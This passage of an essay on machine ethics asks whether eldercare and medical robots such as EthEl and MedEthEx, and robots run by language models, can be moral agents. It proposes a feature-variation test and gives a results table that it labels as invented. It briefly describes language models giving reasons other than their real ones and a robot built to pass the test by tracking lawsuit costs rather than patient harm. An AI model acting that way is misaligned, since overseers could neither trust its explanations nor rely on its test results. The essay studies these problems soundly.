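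EthEl has a little of the last ability, because its decision changes with the doctor's figures, but it can't follow an explanation or rephrase one. A language model can do all of these things in conversation, though not reliably. On an account like Hills's, understanding comes in degrees, so a talking robot might have some. Semler also argues that moral understanding doesn't require consciousness. Neither view implies that the robot grasps what harm is to the person who suffers it, which the understanding reading requires.

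A person who understands her standards can also find fault with them. In 1961, the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that 90% of the doctors he surveyed preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues asked doctors the same question in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. A program trained on experts' verdicts from 1961, by the method the Andersons used for MedEthEx, would have learned to hide the diagnosis and would still be hiding it today unless someone had retrained it. Doctors changed their minds partly because patients and colleagues raised objections that the doctors could see were good.

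None of the scoring machines can do this. GenEth comes closest, because it detects contradictions, but the ethicist has to resolve them. The Google DeepMind models that amended rules for robots did part of the ethicist's job, since they detected when a rule was too crude for a case. But amendments counted as improvements when they brought the rules into closer agreement with people, so in 1961 this process would have moved the rules closer to the views doctors held at the time. A language model can criticise a common medical practice at length if someone asks, but the criticism usually doesn't carry over to later conversations, because the model's weights don't change.

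Still, a trainee who accepts a patient's refusal because her instructor taught her to has weighed the patient's wish, even if she couldn't have worked out for herself that it mattered. So a full moral agent seems to need the ability to revise its standards, but requiring that ability for every decision seems too demanding.

### Answering for a decision

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) describes Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. If Adam asks the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows its recommendation, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow. Yet nobody would think it shallow of Brian to use an app to calculate the compound interest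 on a mortgage, or of Charles to let a good mechanic diagnose his car.

Sparrow's explanation, which he takes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, is that a moral problem belongs to the particular person who faces it. Nobody can take over Adam's decision in the way that anyone competent can do Brian's sum for him. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be for what he did, not for what the app recommended.

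Advice can still help, but its weight depends on who gives it. A sentence that is profound from someone who has faced the same choice may be banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines have no lived experience to give their words weight, and no face or body that could show whether they mean them. Sparrow also can't imagine a machine whose life was blighted by guilt. He concludes that a machine's decisions are not decisions *for it*, so it can't be ethical, and that designers and users face all the moral problems themselves.

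Adam's story shows that he shouldn't hand his decision to an app, but not that the app reasoned badly. The further claim, that a machine can't be ethical because it can't feel remorse, makes the rightness of a decision depend too much on what happens afterwards. Suppose a nurse rightly accepts a patient's refusal and dies in her sleep that night. She still decided well, even though she never had the chance to regret it. Sparrow could answer that she was capable of remorse, and that this affected how seriously she took the decision. That seems true of nurses, but it leaves open whether something else could make a machine consider the patient's interests as consistently.

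Requiring a moral reasoner to have an expressive face is too strict, because people with Möbius syndrome, who are born with paralysed faces, can be wise and feel remorse like anyone else. Sparrow makes a better argument, that no output could show whether a machine's apparent remorse matched anything inside it. Language models have made this problem worse, because they have learned from many human apologies and would probably produce a moving one whether or not there was any remorse behind it.

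Deborah Johnson reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She accepts that a computer's behaviour meets most of the traditional conditions for moral agency, such as having outward effects that can help or harm someone. But she argues that computers lack mental states, above all an intention to act that arises from the agent's own freedom. She still distinguishes computers from falling rocks, because people made computers for a purpose. When EthEl emails the doctor, the Andersons' intentions, the robot's workings and the doctor's use of it all contribute to the action. Johnson wants all three examined, so she calls the computer a moral entity.

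This fits how the decision is divided between the robot and its designers better than either extreme does. Johnson's condition about freedom is harder to defend. Many philosophers think that people can be free even if everything they do has a prior cause. They could ask why a machine that acts on its own assessment doesn't count as free, and Johnson would need to say what extra freedom people have.

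Most critics agree with her about who is responsible. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report that most people who have considered the matter think a human must always be responsible for what a machine does. They also warn against holding people responsible for things they couldn't control. Both concerns apply to the doctor who entered the figure for the harm of a missed dose. The doctor should be held responsible if that figure was careless, but hardly for the robot's failure to recognise a stroke.

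Floridi and Sanders would separate two ideas that these critics treat as one. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they define an agent by the three criteria that Misselhorn applied to her care system: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. They call such an agent a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They describe two agents looking after a hospital patient, where one kills her and the other cures her. They reveal only afterwards that one agent is human and the other artificial, and ask why that should matter.

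On their account, a machine can be accountable without being responsible. It is accountable if it is the source of good or evil, and people may then correct, disconnect or delete it. It is responsible, and so open to praise and blame, only if it has intentions. They compare such machines to dogs, which can do good and harm although nobody thinks they mean well the way people do.

Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what the observer can see, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. A patient who sees only the robot's behaviour may find it autonomous, while a programmer reading the code sees fixed instructions. Comparing these views is useful for tracing a fault, but the definition is too broad. A thermostat that learns when its owner comes home would count as a moral agent, because it could kill a frail woman by switching off the heating in January. Semler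 calls such accounts highly revisionary.

The Andersons set a higher standard, requiring a machine to do the right thing and be able to justify it by citing an acceptable principle that it is following. They hold that consciousness and free will matter only for holding the machine responsible. Their view separates whether a machine decides correctly from whether it is responsible, two questions that people often confuse, and explains how EthEl could decide correctly even though nobody should blame it. They weaken their case by comparing it to Kant's contrast between acting from duty and acting in accordance with it, because they describe acting from duty as *consciously* following a principle, and EthEl does not follow its principle consciously.

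Besides citing a principle, a machine could respond to blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes and need to respond appropriately when people blame them. Similarly, if the woman complained that her care robot should have asked before phoning the doctor, it could explain why it phoned, record the complaint and ask first next time. That would give her much of what she wants from an apology. But the robot would lose nothing by being blamed, so if she wanted someone to bear the blame, she would still have to look for a person.

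### Changing one feature at a time

A tester can find out what a robot's decision depends on without settling these disputes. She takes a single case, changes one feature that matters morally, and checks whether the decision changes, as it should. She then restores that feature, changes one that doesn't matter morally, and checks whether the decision stays the same. Both checks are necessary. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that Haas and colleagues' roadmap includes morally irrelevant considerations among those on which moral competence depends, because a competent judge has to leave them aside.

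For the refused dose, the tester varies the harm of missing the tablet and the tablet's colour. According to the robot's notes, missing a dose either makes no difference or could bring on a stroke. The tablet is either white or pink. She gives the drug the same invented name in every version, so that a language model can't rely on how people usually write about vitamins and heart drugs. Everything else, including the woman's words, stays the same.

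A robot that runs on a language model may answer differently each time, so she runs every version 200 times and counts how often the robot calls the nurse. These results for two robots are invented.

| Harm of missing the dose | Colour | Robot A calls | Robot B calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible stroke | White | 85% | 85% |
| Possible stroke | Pink | 84% | 60% |
| None | White | 6% | 7% |
| None | Pink | 7% | 5% |

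Robot A passes because its difference of one percentage point is smaller than the three or four points that chance alone commonly produces with 200 runs. Robot B also responds to harm, but when a stroke is possible, it calls 25 percentage points less often if the tablet is pink. Something about the colour is affecting its decision, and the tester should find out what it is before anyone relies on the robot.

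EthEl can be tested with pencil and paper. In the earlier example, a heart drug was due at eight, and the robot reminded the patient at ten and emailed the doctor at noon. If the doctor lowers the harm from 2 to 1 and changes nothing else, the difference on harm grows half as fast. It then takes four hours instead of two to reach the bound of 1, so the reminder comes at noon and the email at four. The harm therefore affects when EthEl acts. The colour does not, but EthEl deserves no credit for that because it has no input for colours.

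The same insensitivity makes EthEl fail when the tester changes the woman's reason for refusing, because its timetable does not change. A robot therefore passes or fails on particular features, and passing on one is little evidence that it will pass on another.

The tester also has to be right about what is irrelevant. Patients often recognise their tablets by colour. If the white tablet has turned pink overnight, the woman may suspect that the pharmacy has made a mistake, and a good nurse would check. Colour is then morally relevant, as a particularist might have predicted. To keep it irrelevant, the tester has to add that the pharmacist has confirmed the change and the woman knows about it. Designing the test therefore requires a moral judgment, so the test can compare a robot with our standards but can't show that those standards are right.

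Passing would still not prove that the robot responds to harm itself. A manufacturer that wants to avoid lawsuits might program its robot to call the nurse whenever a missed dose could lead to an expensive claim. Severe harm usually leads to expensive claims and the colour of a tablet doesn't, so the robot would pass without using moral criteria, like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for business. The tester could catch this by changing the expected cost while keeping the harm the same, for example by adding that the patient has signed away her right to sue. But she would have to think of that, and there may be other substitutes for harm that nobody thinks of.

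A careful series of tests could show that harm to the patient, or something that closely tracks it, affects what the robot does, and that some tempting distractions do not. That is worth knowing, but it would not show that the robot understands why a stroke is bad, or that anyone can hold it to account. Block's imaginary machine with its stored replies would also pass if its list covered the tester's cases.

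### The cases compared

The table compares the machines on the parts of the requirements that outsiders can check. "Harm" means the harm of a missed dose for machines that handle medicine, and the danger the machine was built to deal with for the rest. The Utilibot and Misselhorn's system exist only as designs.

| Machine | Does harm alone change its decision? | Can it notice what nobody entered? | Can it revise its standards? | Can it give the reasons it used? |
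|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthEl on the Nao | Yes, through the doctor's figures | No | No | Yes, its principle and scores |
| The Andersons' eldercare robot | Not for different medicines | No | No | Partly, with Liao and colleagues' method |
| Hal | No, it stores verdicts | No | Only with its teacher's verdicts | Yes, the rule and the fact |
| Utilibot | Yes, for its owner's health | No | No | Not described |
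| Winfield's robot | Yes, for physical danger | No | No | No |
| Pontier and Hoorn's reasoner | Yes, through stored figures | No | No | Yes, its weights and totals |
| Misselhorn's system | Yes, as far as its user's ranking allows | No | It learns her ranking but can't question it | Intended |
| Robot run by a language model | Probably, but unproved | Often | In words, seldom lastingly | It gives reasons, perhaps not the real ones |
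| Kumma, the talking bear | Not shown | Not shown | No | It cited a reason and then ignored it |
| A competent nurse | Yes | Often | Yes | Usually, though not always accurately |

The machines that can give their real reasons for a decision can't take new kinds of reasons into account. EthEl's explanation is trustworthy because it decides using only a few numbers, but none of those numbers can represent the woman's dizziness. The language model can take the dizziness into account, but its explanation can't be relied on to give its real reasons. A nurse is not perfectly transparent either, but she does reasonably well at both explaining her reasons and recognizing new ones, which no machine in the table does.

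The machines also differ in where their standards come from. The Andersons drew on ethicists, Cloos drew on physiology, and Misselhorn would draw partly on the user. A language model's standards come from its training text and from people's ratings of its answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that language models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and don't keep to a stable one. A patient might get an answer that favours her autonomy in the morning and one that favours the greater good at night. EthEl wouldn't vary in this way, though its consistency may not be worth much.

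None of the systems understands what harm is to the person who suffers it, and in every case a human being has to bear the blame. The proposals differ only in whether that person is the doctor who enters the figures, the programmer, someone at the company, or the user who ranked her own values. Blame is most awkward to assign in Misselhorn's design. If Karl told the system not to fuss over him and then lay unconscious for a day, he would be partly responsible for his own neglect, and whoever chose the default would be responsible for the rest.

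### Whether to call them moral agents

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins object to describing robots in moral terms. They accept that robots will work in morally charged situations but deny that the robots need moral reasoning to do so. Therapy dogs also work with frail people, and nobody expects them to weigh those people's autonomy. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that much of what engineers call ethics in robots is really safety, and that the word "moral" brings in human ideas unrelated to how the machine works. They propose a moratorium on selling artificial moral agents until somebody gives better reasons for making them.

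Amanda Sharkey had come to a similar view in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017). She reviewed robots whose makers called them ethical, or at least minimally ethical, and found that they worked only in very restricted settings. She too thought that the word "ethical" often described safety features. She saw some merit both in continuing to try to build morally competent robots and in avoiding putting robots in situations where they would need moral competence, but she considered avoidance more responsible.

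Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in *Making Moral Machines* (2020) that there are good reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly. They would replace the general question with narrower ones about which kind of machine to use for which purpose. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, observe that neither side argues from a particular ethical tradition. They argue from Aristotle's and conclude that the sceptics are right for a deeper reason: a machine's operations are never voluntary actions.

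The objection about safety fits some cases much better than others. "Safe" adequately describes Winfield's robot, which keeps people out of holes. But the safest way to treat the man who refused an antibiotic would be to keep pressing him until he took it. MedEthEx advised accepting his refusal, although refusing might kill him. That advice put his wishes ahead of his safety, and "moral" is the ordinary word for that kind of consideration. "Agent" is harder to justify, and the Andersons could drop the word without weakening their work.

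Avoiding moral decisions is also less simple than it sounds. If a family follows Sharkey's advice and buys a device that makes no moral decisions but calls a nurse whenever the old woman refuses a tablet, the nurse will hear about every refusal, even of vitamins. The old woman may hate that, and nobody will have taken it into account unless the designer did.
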